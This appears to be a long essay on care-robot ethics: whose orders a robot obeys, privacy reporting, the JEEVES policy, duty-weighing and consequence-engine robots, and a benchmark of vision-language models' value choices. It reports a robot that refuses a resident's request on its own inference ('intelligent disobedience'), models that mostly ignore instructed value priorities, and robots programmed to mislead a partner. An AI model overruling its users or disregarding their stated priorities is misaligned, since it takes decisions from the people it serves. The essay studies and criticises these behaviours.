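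When a robot has replaced every other way for Emma to get to the kitchen, refusing to help her drink has the same effect as stopping her. One might object that nobody has to help her drink, since a friend who refuses to buy her gin does not violate her autonomy. But she does not depend on that friend to get to the kitchen. If her daughter visits every day, the robot's refusal restricts her less.

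Emma's choices also affect other people. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, report discussions of Louis, a fictional 75-year-old who does not want the robot to tell his family when he falls. After one fall he could not get up for some time and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to take turns sitting with him. Some participants, including older ones, thought the family's interests should count. Jenkins and Draper agree, and argue that a carer's serious interest can outweigh an older person's trivial one. If Emma's daughter has to give up work to nurse her, the drink is not only Emma's business, though it hardly follows that the daughter should control the robot.

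### The argument from health

Other readers of the poll thought that the robot should do "what's best for the patient". Their argument needs three premises: the robot is there to look after Emma's health, the drink will harm her health, and a machine should not work against the purpose it was installed for. If all three are true, the robot should refuse.

The first premise is not quite true of Emma, whose robot is there to fetch and cook. The premise about damage is true of drinking in general, but refusing a drink can be dangerous too. When a heavy drinker stops suddenly, withdrawal can cause seizures and even death, so a robot that cuts off a woman who cannot reach the cupboard may do more harm than the gin. She may also try to reach the cupboard herself and fall. A doctor who wanted her to stop would plan it with her, so a robot that refuses because of one line in her medical record follows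 that doctor's advice poorly.

The argument is stronger when somebody has accepted a robot as part of a treatment. Some of the older people in ACCOMPANY thought that a patient who agrees to have a robot at home to help her recover has also agreed to cooperate with it. One of them added that this assumes nobody had told the patient to take the robot or go into a care home. Draper and colleagues would let the patient refuse to cooperate, but would also let the provider take the robot away if the aims were reasonable and she had understood them in advance. Losing the robot would be hard on a patient who also relies on it to make her dinner. Draper and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the jobs between several simpler robots, so that a patient who refuses to do her exercises loses only the robot that helps with them.

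### The argument from a carer's loyalty

A nurse whose wages come from an insurer should still act for the patient. A similar argument covers robots:

1. Anyone who takes on a carer's role owes loyalty to the patient before whoever pays.
2. A care robot takes over part of a carer's role.
3. Therefore it should act for the patient, even if a hospital or insurer owns it.

A robot can't owe anybody loyalty, but the argument still holds if the duty falls on the people who supply the robot. They should not give it a nurse's role and then have it serve someone other than its user.

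What loyalty demands is less clear. A loyal nurse might pour Emma a small sherry or pour the bottle down the sink. People also disagree about whether a care robot has a nurse's role at all. Jenkins and Draper noticed that participants changed their view of what the robot was to whichever best supported their opinion of the case at hand. Someone who thinks of it as a servant will expect it to fetch the gin, while someone who thinks of it as part of the medical team may not.

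Loyalty rules out a robot that counts Emma's drinks for the insurer, but it does not settle whether the robot should bring her one. It still seems the best of the four arguments about ownership. Owning the robot entitles the hospital to decide which services it offers and when to take it back, but not how Emma spends her evenings.

### What the robot tells the nurse

A robot that obeys its user can still report on her to others. Jenkins and Draper drew on 21 focus groups with 123 older people, relatives and professional carers. In one of their invented cases, Marie, who is 78 and has ulcers, likes the robot to remind her about her antibiotics but not about raising her leg. She is not honest with her nurse about how much she moves, and the robot has information that shows this. Telling the nurse seems reasonable if the robot is an extension of the healthcare team, but if it is Marie's companion,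 she has some reason to expect it to keep the information private.

The older people's groups were the most willing to let the robot pass on information about its user. One participant said there was no point in having the robot otherwise, though others in those groups called such monitoring unethical or "Big Brother-ish". Professional carers had a different worry, and one imagined a device that somebody could program "to turn against me". The groups may have differed because the older people were thinking about Marie and the carers about themselves.

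Relatives are a harder case than nurses. Confidentiality suggests that the robot should not give medical information to Marie's daughter. But a daughter who used to count how often her mother got up would then know less than before, and might feel that she ranked below a machine. Many participants also thought that Louis's sons should make decisions about him rather than his daughters-in-law, although the women did much of the caring. A single "family" setting would not account for these differences between relatives.

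Jenkins and Draper conclude that safety should come before companionship, but they look for gentler ways to share information. The nurse and Marie could go through the robot's record together, or Marie could decide in advance who sees what and review the decision from time to time. Neither option settles what the robot should do if Marie tells it to say nothing and the nurse asks it directly. It could honestly reply that Marie has not agreed to share that information, although any nurse will guess what that means.

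### What the robot could do about the drink

Designers have more options than fetching the gin or refusing:

| Response | In its favour | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | Emma decides | It keeps pouring when she can no longer judge |
| Refuse | It prevents harm when the drink is dangerous | Sudden withdrawal, or a fall on the way to the cupboard |
| Remind her, then obey | She hears the advice and still decides | She learns to ask twice |
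| Alert someone | A person can judge what the robot cannot | She hides her drinking or switches the robot off |
| Leave out the function | The robot never has to judge | People who drink moderately lose it too |
| Agree on rules at set-up | She decides while sober | She changes her mind, or relatives push her into it |

Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023*, propose a robot that politely refuses some requests. They call this "intelligent disobedience", after the way trainers teach guide dogs to ignore unsafe commands. Their example is Mohammed, a care-home resident with respiratory problems and depression, who wants to relax and asks for his bag. The robot starts with standing objectives, such as the residents' health. It identifies what he wants now, infers how he plans to achieve it, and checks whether that plan conflicts with the standing objectives.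 If it does, the robot looks for an alternative. It offers Mohammed chewing gum, and when he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants a cigarette. It then refuses and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

Paster and colleagues admit that the bag might have had a phone in it. They also concede that the scheme assumes Mohammed wants to stay healthy, and that it gives no guidance when several users want different things. If he prefers to smoke, the robot is overruling him rather than helping him reach his own goal by a better route. The care home bans smoking anyway, so the robot could have told him about the rule without guessing what was in his bag.

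People disagree widely about how much authority a machine should have. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) reports that participants in one study never wanted a robot to judge patients, while others wanted it to make people take their medicine, even by using the doctor's voice.

One reader of the Emma poll suggested a robot that refuses once or twice and then obeys. This fits a distinction that some older people in ACCOMPANY drew between persuading a person and preventing her from acting. It gives Emma time to change her mind but leaves the decision to her. The reminder has to be honest, though. One French participant was willing to trick another invented character, the lonely Frank, into looking at an online fishing forum by pretending to press the wrong button. A relative might be forgiven for doing this once, but designers should not build such deception into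 a robot.

Designers who leave out a care robot's ability to fetch alcohol make the same decision for every user, including a ninety-year-old woman who has one glass of sherry on Sundays. So the choice isn't neutral, even though the robot never refuses Emma in particular. Leaving out a function makes more sense when hardly anybody needs a robot to do it, such as fetching a gun.

Another reader suggested that the patient and doctor go through the programming together. While sober, Emma could tell the robot to bring no more than two drinks an evening and to ignore later orders until morning. People call this a Ulysses contract, after the sailor who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. It improves on the other responses because it protects her health through a limit she chose herself. It seems the best default for someone like Emma, if she agrees to it freely.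 She should be able to cancel it, perhaps with a day's delay so that she cannot lift the limit while she is drinking.

Someone also has to control who can change the robot's settings. Jenkins and Draper point out that an adjustable robot will suit more people, but a domineering relative can adjust it too. A robot with fixed settings avoids that danger by treating everyone alike.

### JEEVES, a robot that acts for the mother

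Students have tried to write whole policies for cases like these. *Roboethics as a Design Challenge* (2022) describes the first roboethics competition, held in 2021, in which teams programmed a simulated robot to deliver things around a home. According to Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021), the household consisted of a single mother who worked as a police officer, her teenage daughter, the daughter's college-aged boyfriend, a baby and a dog. The home also contained alcohol, the mother's work documents and her handgun. Seven teams tried the task, but only one submitted a full entry.

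That entry was JEEVES, by four graduate students in Toronto. It had three principles: prevent harm, respect privacy, and treat the robot as an extension of the mother, so that it does only what she would accept. From these the students derived five rules:

1. The owner of an item can have the robot deliver it to anyone in the house, and nobody else can.
2. The robot rejects any delivery that would create a hazard.
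3. It delivers no alcohol when the mother is out.
4. Whoever receives an item must know how to use it without damaging it.
5. The robot rejects a delivery if someone nearby should not have the item. It will not bring chocolate into a room with the dog, for instance.

The robot therefore brings the boyfriend beer only if the mother orders it, and brings her work documents only to her. The rules are easy to understand, and they rightly distinguish the owner of an item from the person who asks for it.

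Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021) reports an online poll of 172 people in the United States and Canada. About 43% thought JEEVES dealt effectively with the ethical problems, about 18% thought it did not, and the rest were undecided. About 60% disliked the assumption that the mother's intentions and choices are always good. More people seemed to value privacy than physical safety, possibly because they did not believe the robot could hurt anyone.

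The judges found cases in which the rules failed. They asked what would happen if the mother and a long-term girlfriend had bought the robot together, or if the mother was drunk and made a bad decision. One judge described a birthday present of jewellery that belongs to the daughter but could choke the baby. Under the first rule, the robot should bring the jewellery to the daughter, but under the fifth it must not do so while the baby is in the room. Another judge imagined the daughter asking for her mother's gun during an armed burglary.

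The case of the drunk mother is the most serious of these, because the whole design depends on her judgement. The burglar case seems less damaging, because a robot that gives a teenager a gun whenever she reports a burglar would be more dangerous than one that always refuses, even if refusing has a terrible result in one case.

JEEVES does not settle Emma's case either. If she takes the mother's place, she owns the gin and is at home, so the robot should bring it. But the second rule forbids hazards, and somebody has to decide whether gin is a hazard to an alcoholic. *Machine ethics in care* discusses a different scheme, in which a care robot would be the "moral avatar" of its user. That might work for Emma, who lives alone, but it does not settle whose avatar the robot should be in JEEVES's household, which has more than one person.

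Five teams entered in 2022, and Open Roboethics Institute's *Second Roboethics Competition* (2022) summarises their policies:

- *Value Trained Fetch-Bot* learns by trial and error, from a reward for fetching items from the permitted areas of the house.
- *R2D2* uses a database of risk ratings to put a number on the danger of each situation.
- *Emotion and Context Aware Behaviour Trees* has the robot check who is asking, their emotional state, what they asked for before and what is going on around them.
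- *EthioFetch* checks that the delivery is safe and that both the person asking and the destination have permission.
- *Ethical Home Robot* checks the rules for the object and the cognitive state of the person asking, follows safety procedures on the way, and asks for feedback afterwards.

Only the last would take direct account of Emma or JEEVES's mother being drunk, and only if the robot could detect it. Somebody has to grant the permissions for EthioFetch and decide how much risk is too much for R2D2. In each case, a person has to answer the question about Emma before the software can apply the answer. The competition has since become a teaching exercise, and in LearnRoboethics' *Teaching Modules* students identify the people affected and their conflicting values before writing any policy.

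### When neither value gives way

Even when everyone involved discusses the problem together, Emma's independence and her health may still be at odds. Felber, Lipworth and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons*, take three terms for this from value sensitive design. In a *design trade-off*, serving one value means serving the other less. The term *value conflict* leaves open whether this is so, while treating the problem as a *value tension* means looking for a design that keeps both values intact. A team that decides too early that it faces a trade-off may miss an easy solution.

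One such solution is to agree on an action without agreeing on the reason. Emma and her doctor might both accept one glass with dinner, Emma because she enjoys it and the doctor because cutting down slowly is safer. In an example from Felber and colleagues, a machine takes over blood-pressure readings on condition that the carer spends the time saved exercising with the patient. This makes the carer more efficient while preserving the patient's human contact.

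A team can also build a robot that can adapt to changes in people's values and wait in the hope that those values change, but waiting doesn't help someone who is getting ill. The team could instead adopt a moral theory that ranks the values, but choosing a theory may be as arbitrary as choosing between the values, and the theory may override what older people themselves care about. Or the team could measure the effects of each design. Counting drinks and falls is useful, but it can't determine how many falls an independent evening is worth. Philosophers call such values *incommensurable* because no common unit measures both.

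For cases that remain, Felber and colleagues propose *voluntarist reasons*, an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. When our reasons favour neither option, we can commit ourselves to one, and the commitment gives us a new reason to choose it. Someone torn between two good careers, for example, might decide to be the sort of person who teaches. Felber and colleagues say this is not arbitrary, because the person has to engage with the choice and stand behind it.

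Their own examples fit the idea less well. They imagine designers who adopt pill-sorting machines because carers are scarce. But a shortage of carers is a good, ordinary reason, so these designers had not run out of ordinary reasons.

They also ask whose commitment counts, and think it reasonable to give precedence to older people, as the main users. One could go further, because a commitment creates a reason for the person who makes it, and a care company cannot give Emma a reason to stay sober by resolving on her behalf. So the proposal supports a limit Emma sets for herself, but not one the company sets for her. If the company has to choose a default before it meets her, it should choose one she can easily reverse.

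### Who gives NEO its orders

Companies have begun to answer the ownership question in contracts and app settings. One example is NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores from 1X Technologies. In August 2026, the company planned to deliver it to its first private customers in the United States by the end of the year, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*. eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help* lists it at $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription.

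1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) define "you" as the individual placing the pre-order, and accepting the terms includes consenting to the privacy policy. If a man orders a NEO for his mother, he is the one who consents, although the robot will be in her house. If he gets the robot by subscription, 1X presumably still owns it, so the owner, the customer and the person it helps may all be different.

The most sensitive permission is for remote operators, 1X staff who can see through the robot's cameras and control it when it cannot manage a task alone. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that they take over only on request. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions* summarises the company's other assurances: the owner must approve the operator, the software blurs people, and the operator must respect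 no-go zones the user sets in the app.

These protections are sensible for a man who lives alone with his own robot, but they protect his mother less well if he has the app, since he could approve an operator while she is getting dressed. A button on the robot that lets anyone in the room end a remote session would give her a veto even if she isn't the owner.

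## How designing for a value differs from programming a robot to judge

A button that ends a remote session protects a woman's privacy even though the robot knows nothing about privacy. Somebody decided that she should have a veto, and an engineer wired it in. Another robot might protect her by working out from its own camera pictures that she is getting dressed and that a stranger should not look in just now. On most mornings the two robots would do the same thing, but three questions separate them:

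1. Who settles what the value demands?
2. Do they settle it before the robot goes into use, or while it is working?
3. Who can inspect the decision and answer for it?

People at the company decided what privacy requires when they fitted the button, and anyone can check the button by pressing it. The other robot computes what privacy requires while it is operating. The company is still accountable for that robot's behavior but may be unable to explain it.

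### From a lift to a free choice

Most machines fall somewhere between these two. Here are five, roughly in order of how much they leave to the software:

| Machine | Who settles what the value demands | When | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift that keeps patient and nurse face to face | The designer | Before use | Anyone who looks at it |
| Fixed permission table | The company or the customer | Before use | Anyone with access to the table |
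| Algorithm with a guaranteed minimum share | Whoever sets the share | Before use | Anyone with the formula and a log of turns |
| Program that weighs duties | The people who supply cases and scores, then the program in new cases | Partly before, partly during | A specialist who can read the rule |
| Vision-language model choosing freely | The model | During use | Nobody completely |

A designer could keep the sling of van Wynsberghe's nursing-home lift low and put the controls on the frame, so the nurse stands in front of the patient at eye level. The lift makes no decisions, and the nurse may still look away from the patient.

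ElliQ, the talking home assistant, is an example of a robot with a permission table. According to *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026), it can notify a caregiver if its user is not feeling well, but it cannot access her financial data even if she asks. JEEVES's delivery rules worked in much the same way. The financial rule is clear, provided that the engineers have blocked access to the accounts and not just told a language model to decline. The caregiver rule is less clear because, although somebody gave ElliQ permission to call, the software has to decide whether a bad night's sleep counts as not feeling well.

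The minimum-share algorithm also makes decisions while it is running. Nobody could have known in advance who would get the seventeenth turn, because that depends on how fast each person turns out to be. But speed is a fact that the algorithm measures, and people chose the standard it applies. A thermostat decides when to switch on the boiler in the same sense. So a decision isn't a moral judgement just because the machine makes it while running. The distinction between designing for a value and programming a robot to judge is clear when the machine only has to find facts and people have already settled what to do about them.

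The distinction between designing for a value and programming a robot to judge blurs because many useful words, such as "hazard", "distress" and "harm", mix fact and value. If JEEVES had to work out whether Emma's gin is a hazard, it would be deciding part of what her welfare requires, even though its rule looks as fixed as ElliQ's.

The "moral avatar" proposed in *Machine ethics in care* blurs the line in another way. Such robots would work without constant supervision by human carers, so they would have to handle moral situations by themselves, but according to the user's own values. The user would decide beforehand what matters to her, and the robot would judge what those values require in situations she hadn't anticipated.

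Scheutz, Malle and Briggs (2015), in *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots*, describe a system that detects some violations of norms, consults an ethical reasoner when every option breaks one, and keeps a trace of its actions so that it can justify them. A nurse could use the trace to find out which norm the robot broke. The trace is useful, but the robot, rather than a person, still made the judgement.

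The last row of the table is the hardest to inspect. Moor suggested in 2009 testing a robot's ethical competence by asking it to justify its decisions. He thought this more credible than comparing its decisions with people's, since people disagree. His test made sense when a machine that could justify itself at all would have been remarkable. A language model can now write a persuasive defence of nearly anything, including the option it rejected, so its stated reasons are weak evidence of how it chose.

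### Fair treatment without a concept of fairness

A coin toss is a fair way to decide who bats first, even though a coin has no concept of fairness. The minimum-share algorithm is only a little more complicated. It contains a guaranteed share, a count of each person's turns and a score, but nothing that represents fairness. It can still treat two workers fairly, because fair treatment depends on how the turns are divided and on what grounds, not on what happens inside the system that divides them.

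If grounds are reasons, and only a thing with a mind can have reasons, then the reasons belong to the people who chose the rule, and a worker who feels cheated can argue with those people. Moor's contrast between acting according to ethics and acting from it echoes Kant, whose shopkeeper charges every customer the same price because it is good for business. The shopkeeper may not deserve any credit, but his customers still pay a fair price. Moor similarly points out that a chess program has no consciousness but plays well as long as it gets the right information and processes it well.

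An algorithm's lack of the concept behind its rule matters when the rule doesn't fit the situation. Suppose a patient sleeps through her turn with the therapy robot because a nurse gave her a sedative. The log shows that she had her guaranteed share. A therapist would see at once that she had missed her session, but the algorithm has no way to detect this.

Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, want robots that can handle cases their programmers didn't foresee. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the couple imagine two care home residents who want the television remote at the same time. The robot gives it to one and explains to the other that she watched her programme yesterday. They call this "a surprisingly tough feat" for a machine. Recording who had the remote last seems enough to settle this dispute, but it wouldn't tell the robot who should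 get a new book. The Andersons want the same principle to decide both cases, without anyone writing a rule about books.

### The Andersons' medication reminder

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had given real robots moral principles, the Andersons' and Winfield's own. They called even those principles limited.

The Great Bend Tribune reports that the Andersons began with a program based on utilitarianism and then turned to the philosopher David Ross. Ross held that we have several *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises and doing no harm, each of which binds us unless another outweighs it. He gave no rule for deciding between conflicting duties, so the Andersons had a computer learn one from cases on which ethicists agree.

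Their test case is a patient who refuses her medicine. Should the robot tell a nurse or doctor? Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, explain how the program represents this. Each action gets a score for how far it satisfies a duty (positive) or violates it (negative). In their example, saying nothing scores −1 for preventing harm and +1 for respecting autonomy. Telling someone scores +1 and −1. The program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. If the ethicist thinks that the robot should tell someone in this case, the result is:

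(1 − (−1), −1 − 1) = (2, −2)

So here a gain of two degrees in preventing harm justifies a loss of two degrees in autonomy. From a set of such cases, the program uses inductive logic to find a general rule that agrees with all of them. In the full version there is also a duty to do the patient good, with scores from −2 to +2, while the other two run from −1 to +1. Writing Δ for how much better telling does than staying silent, the robot should tell someone if at least one of these lines is true:

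- Δharm prevention ≥ 1
- Δbenefit ≥ 3
- Δharm prevention ≥ −1, and Δbenefit ≥ −3, and Δautonomy ≥ −1

Preventing harm counts for more than doing good, since one degree of harm prevented is enough, compared with three degrees of good done. The last line covers cases in which telling someone takes away little of the patient's autonomy.

This rule is short enough to check by hand, and it gives an odd result. Its last line approves telling a nurse even when telling is worse than silence on all three duties, by one degree of harm, three of benefit and one of autonomy. Such a case would hardly ever arise, because telling a nurse seldom does any harm. The program looks for the most general rule that fits its cases, and presumably none of those cases ruled out this result. The Andersons call the rule's verdicts on untested cases provisional, which seems right.

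They put the rule into Nao, the small humanoid from the Space Invaders study. A doctor first enters when the patient should take the medicine, the most harm that missing it could do and how long that harm would take, and the most good the medicine could do and how long before she loses that benefit. The robot then recalculates the scores as time passes. It reminds her when reminding becomes preferable to leaving her alone, and emails the doctor only when she could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit. If she skips a drug she needs within hours, the robot will soon remind her again, but it might never do so for a vitamin.

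The Andersons devised an "Ethical Turing Test" to check the rules by comparing the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. They report that the test verified the rules produced by GenEth, a program that derives such rules from a dialogue with ethicists. The test does not measure how patients fare. Since GenEth built the rules to fit ethicists' answers, one would expect a good deal of agreement with ethicists on similar cases.

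People did most of the judging here, and they finished most of it before the robot encountered a patient. Ethicists decided the cases and a doctor supplied the harms and benefits. *Robot Be Good* states explicitly that the learning takes place while the software is being designed, and that the finished rule is then fixed. The Andersons would also keep machines from deciding anything on which ethicists disagree, so a robot probably wouldn't be allowed to decide about Emma's gin. It also helps that someone can trace any choice to the line of the rule that produced it and the cases behind that line.

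Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, suggests that the system is better described as being about patient reminders than about ethics. That is a little harsh, because the robot does apply its rule to combinations of scores that no ethicist considered. But three duties on these scales allow only 5 × 9 × 5 = 225 combinations of differences, and an ethicist could review them all in a week.

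The Andersons later went from three duties to seven, adding duties to honour commitments, stay ready for work, interact with people and keep patients from becoming immobile. Michael Anderson told the Great Bend Tribune that the robot works out the right thing to do every hundredth of a second. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, ran the approach on a simulated robot and a real one. If each of the seven differences could take five values, there would be 78,125 combinations, more than any ethicist will read through. People would still have written every score and approved every training case, but more of the answers would come from the program.

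### Winfield's robot and the hole

The other project did not use a list of duties. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", a simulation of itself, its surroundings and anyone else there, in which it could try out actions before taking them. The robot could therefore predict what would happen if it did nothing while a person walked towards a hole.

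The paper illustrates this with a robot that has four options. Each gets a danger score for the robot and one for the human, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the human |
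| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

Under the rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that leaves the human least unsafe. Here it moves ahead and to the right, accepting a slow collision to keep her out of the hole.

The real robot had about 30 options. Every half second, a laptop connected over WiFi simulated each of them ten seconds ahead, because the robot's own computer was too weak. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes how the robot chose among them. Each action's score was a weighted sum based on how close it would bring the robot to its goal and to the "humans", and on whether it would leave the robot or a "human" in danger. The robot took the action with the highest score.

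The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm across, and other robots played the humans. These robots could not detect the hole, but they swerved automatically when something came near. On its own, the ethical robot went round the hole every time. When one "human" headed for the hole, the ethical robot got there first and made the "human" swerve, also every time.

Then the team added a second "human". In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, even though there was enough time to save one. Winfield (2014) explains in a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot* that the robot sometimes set off towards one, detected the other, changed course and arrived too late for both. Its successes were largely luck. No two runs began in exactly the same way, so sometimes it detected danger to one "human" slightly earlier and was already on its way.

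Winfield had left out a rule for choosing between them on purpose, partly because he thought that ethicists should write it and not engineers, and partly to see what a balanced dilemma would do. His scruple about ethicists is reasonable if the rule would favour children over adults, say. But the robot did not need a theory of whose life matters more. It worked out its choice afresh every half second, with no memory of having made one, and a rule that it should finish the rescue it had started would probably have saved somebody in most of those 14 runs. One of Winfield's readers pointed out that Isaac Asimov had thought of this. In one of his novels, a robot faced with an exact tie picks at random and sticks to its choice. (In a later demonstration, programmed by Dieter Vanderelst, Winfield, in *Could we make a moral machine?*, shows an indecisive robot that manages to save both.)

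The perfect score with one "human" should be treated with some caution, because the engineers told the robot where the hole was and real people do not reliably step aside when a machine rolls at them. Sharkey thinks keeping someone out of a hole is a matter of safety, not ethics. She also complains that the robot's preferences came from its programmers. According to Elektor, Winfield answers this sort of criticism by saying that a machine programmed to behave ethically can still be ethical, although unlike an adult human it can't choose to be otherwise.

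People had settled the moral question in advance by deciding that the robot should accept danger to itself to spare a human something worse. The robot had to work out which movement would do that. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), a paper about a related experiment, clearly shows the programmers' role. In that experiment, the robot has information about which of two buttons is correct and stops its partner from choosing the wrong one. Sharkey describes how Vanderelst and Winfield then programmed a competitive version, which got to the right button first and blocked the partner, and an aggressive one, which sent the partner to the wrong button. The ability to predict what others will do was equally useful in all three versions.

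A second version of the consequence engine ran on Nao robots. It tested only a sample of the possible options, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). This lets the robot handle a larger world, though it may never consider the best option.

### Household scenes with no right answer

One of these systems received the harms as numbers and the other received the hole's location as coordinates, so neither had to understand a scene. A vision-language model works from the scene itself and can choose among actions that nobody has scored. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses a benchmark called RobotValues to measure what such models choose when values conflict.

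In one of its scenes, a woman crouches crying against a hallway wall, and there is water on the floor. The robot could mop up before somebody slips or try to comfort her. In another, the robot has been told to clear a storage room for new shelves and comes in with an empty bin while the owner is absorbed in a box of mementos. No option in either scene is meant to be plainly right.

The benchmark has 8,707 scenes and 59,612 actions, or nearly seven actions per scene. Each scene consists of a picture from the robot's point of view, a short description of its task and what has happened so far, and the list of actions. Language models wrote the text, in several steps:

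1. A model receives a few facts about a real respondent to the World Values Survey, such as age, country and household size, along with a room and a time of day. It writes a situation in which reasonable people could disagree about what the robot should do, and lists the people affected.
2. It proposes 17 actions, each meant to serve a different value from two earlier lists of values for robots.
3. For each action, it writes what each affected person might think, in the first person, and whether they would support it.
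4. From these reactions, a model extracts the value that the action puts first. The labels can be very specific, for example "gentle deference to support elderly independence".
5. Another model sorts each label into one of ten broad norms: safety, consideration, privacy, security (of sensitive information), efficiency, compliance with social rules, obeying the owner's commands, accommodation of what people are doing, honesty and loyalty to the owner.

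An image generator then drew the scene. Automatic checks removed scenes and actions that were unrealistic or reckless, and one researcher spent about 30 hours checking the remaining pictures for extra fingers and impossible rooms. Of 16,000 scenarios, 54% were kept.

Taking the labels from people's imagined reactions is a good idea, because the value of an action depends on its context. Turning off a light may save energy or help a baby sleep.

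### What the models preferred

Han and colleagues tested ten open models that robotics researchers use, including versions of Qwen3-VL, Cosmos-Reason2, Molmo2 and InternVL3. Most are small, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. They left out general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and could not afford to run Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on all the scenes.

At first they simply asked each model for the most appropriate action, five times per scene with the options in a different order. Counting the answers would be misleading, since 27% of the actions serve safety and only 8% serve privacy. So they used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each value a strength w based on which actions win when both are on offer:

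P(i chosen over j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

For instance, if safety had a strength of 3 and privacy a strength of 1, a safety action would beat a privacy action three times out of four.

Model after model ranked safety and accommodation high and privacy and security low. No single choice of this kind is a mistake. A robot that hears someone fall in the shower, for example, should go in. But a robot that nearly always ranks privacy low has a policy on privacy that neither its owner nor the person in the shower chose. Probably no one at the company that trained the model chose it either.

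Telling the robot what to put first does not reliably correct this. The researchers named one of the ten norms in the prompt and checked whether the model picked an action labelled with that norm. The models picked one 65% to 80% of the time when the norm matched what they would have done anyway, but only 13% to 25% of the time when it conflicted, an average failure rate of about 80%.

Picking at random would have been right about 20% of the time in the conflicting cases, and six of the ten models did worse than that. A model that ignored the instruction and stuck to its usual choice would have scored zero, because in these cases that choice was wrong by definition. So the instruction had some effect, but too little to help someone who wants the robot to stay out of the bathroom. Strangely, models also failed at least a fifth of the time when their usual choice was the right one.

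### Why telling them did not work

A model might fail because it does not correctly identify which action serves which value. To check this, Han and colleagues showed the models single actions and asked which norm each one served. When the models answered correctly, they followed instructions more often, but still in only 16% to 29% of the conflicting cases. A model can therefore correctly label closing the door as the action that serves privacy, be instructed to put privacy first, and still leave the door open.

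The appendix is more encouraging. All ten models did better in conflicting cases when the prompt named the specific value of an action instead of the broad norm, and the best reached 31%. This is still poor, but presumably fewer actions counted as correct, so the improvement may be larger than it looks. It fits the idea behind the values hierarchy that a word like "privacy" gives the builder (or here the model) too little guidance.

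Training helped far more. The researchers fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on 70% of the scenes, which means they trained it further on examples with the right answers. On scenes it had not seen, its accuracy in conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%. Nobody had trained the models to follow this kind of instruction before, so their failure doesn't look like a deep limit on what such models can do. But the gain carried over only weakly to a set of questions and answers unrelated to robots, where accuracy rose from 48% to 53.5%.

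Even with the trained model, the robot still does much of the judging, because the user names the value but the model determines what that value requires in the hallway. Someone also has to be entitled to name the value, because a mother's robot may now obey a daughter who types "efficiency first" into it.

### What invented scenes can't show

RobotValues includes no real households, which is understandable, since filming people in their bathrooms to study privacy would invade their privacy. Language models instead invented the situations, options, reactions and labels. If an action is labelled as putting privacy first, one model extracted that label from another model's guess about how a resident might feel, and a real 80-year-old woman might have minded something else.

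Five models from three families wrote the text, so the scenes are less likely to reflect the habits of any one model, though they may still reflect habits the models share.

The checks are decent but uneven. Two of the researchers labelled about a hundred samples at each stage and compared their verdicts with the automatic judge's, using the F1 score, which combines wrong acceptances and wrong rejections and equals 1 when there are none. The headline averages run from 0.88 to 0.98, but the appendix gives 0.68 for the decision that mattered at the first stage, whether to keep a scenario. The judge therefore probably accepted a fair number of scenarios that a person would have rejected.

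The scenes also can't show how often a household robot will face a conflict, because the prompts asked for conflicts. Each action is assigned only one value, though mopping the floor near a crying woman might be considerate as well as safe. The model picks an action from a list at a single moment, and never has to carry it out or see how the woman reacts. The ten models are small and open, so they are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026, though they may be more representative of the robots people can afford.

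### Written constitutions for robots

Han and colleagues contrast their benchmark with research on whether robots' actions are safe, much of which comes from Google DeepMind. Its AutoRT project (2024) used language and vision models to propose tasks for a fleet of robots in office buildings and to check the proposals against a written "robot constitution". Some of the rules adapted Asimov's laws. Others were more practical and barred tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. As further safeguards, the robots stopped if the force on their joints got too high, and a human supervisor stayed within sight with a switch to turn them off.

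In 2025 Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind had models write the constitutions. They generated undesirable situations from pictures of real places and hospital reports of injuries, then drew rules from those situations. A further process added exceptions and nuance to the rules. On their test set, ASIMOV, the best generated constitution led to the same verdict as people in 84.3% of cases, a higher rate than with human-written constitutions or with none.

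The result is encouraging for anyone who wants a robot to refuse dangerous requests, but roughly one in six verdicts still differs from people's. The verdicts are also about whether an action is desirable or safe, which is easier to agree on than whether to mop the floor or comfort the woman.

A constitution is about halfway between a permission table and a free choice. Somebody fixes the text before the robot goes to work, and anyone who obtains it can read it and object. If a model drafted the text, people need to read it even more carefully, or no person will have decided what the rules should be. But the planner still interprets the rules during use, and how much that matters depends on the rule. "Do not pick up knives" leaves the robot little to decide, while "Respect people's privacy" leaves it to choose among seven possible actions with only the word "privacy" to guide it. The models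 in RobotValues went wrong in making this kind of choice.

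## Arguments for and against leaving moral judgement to robots

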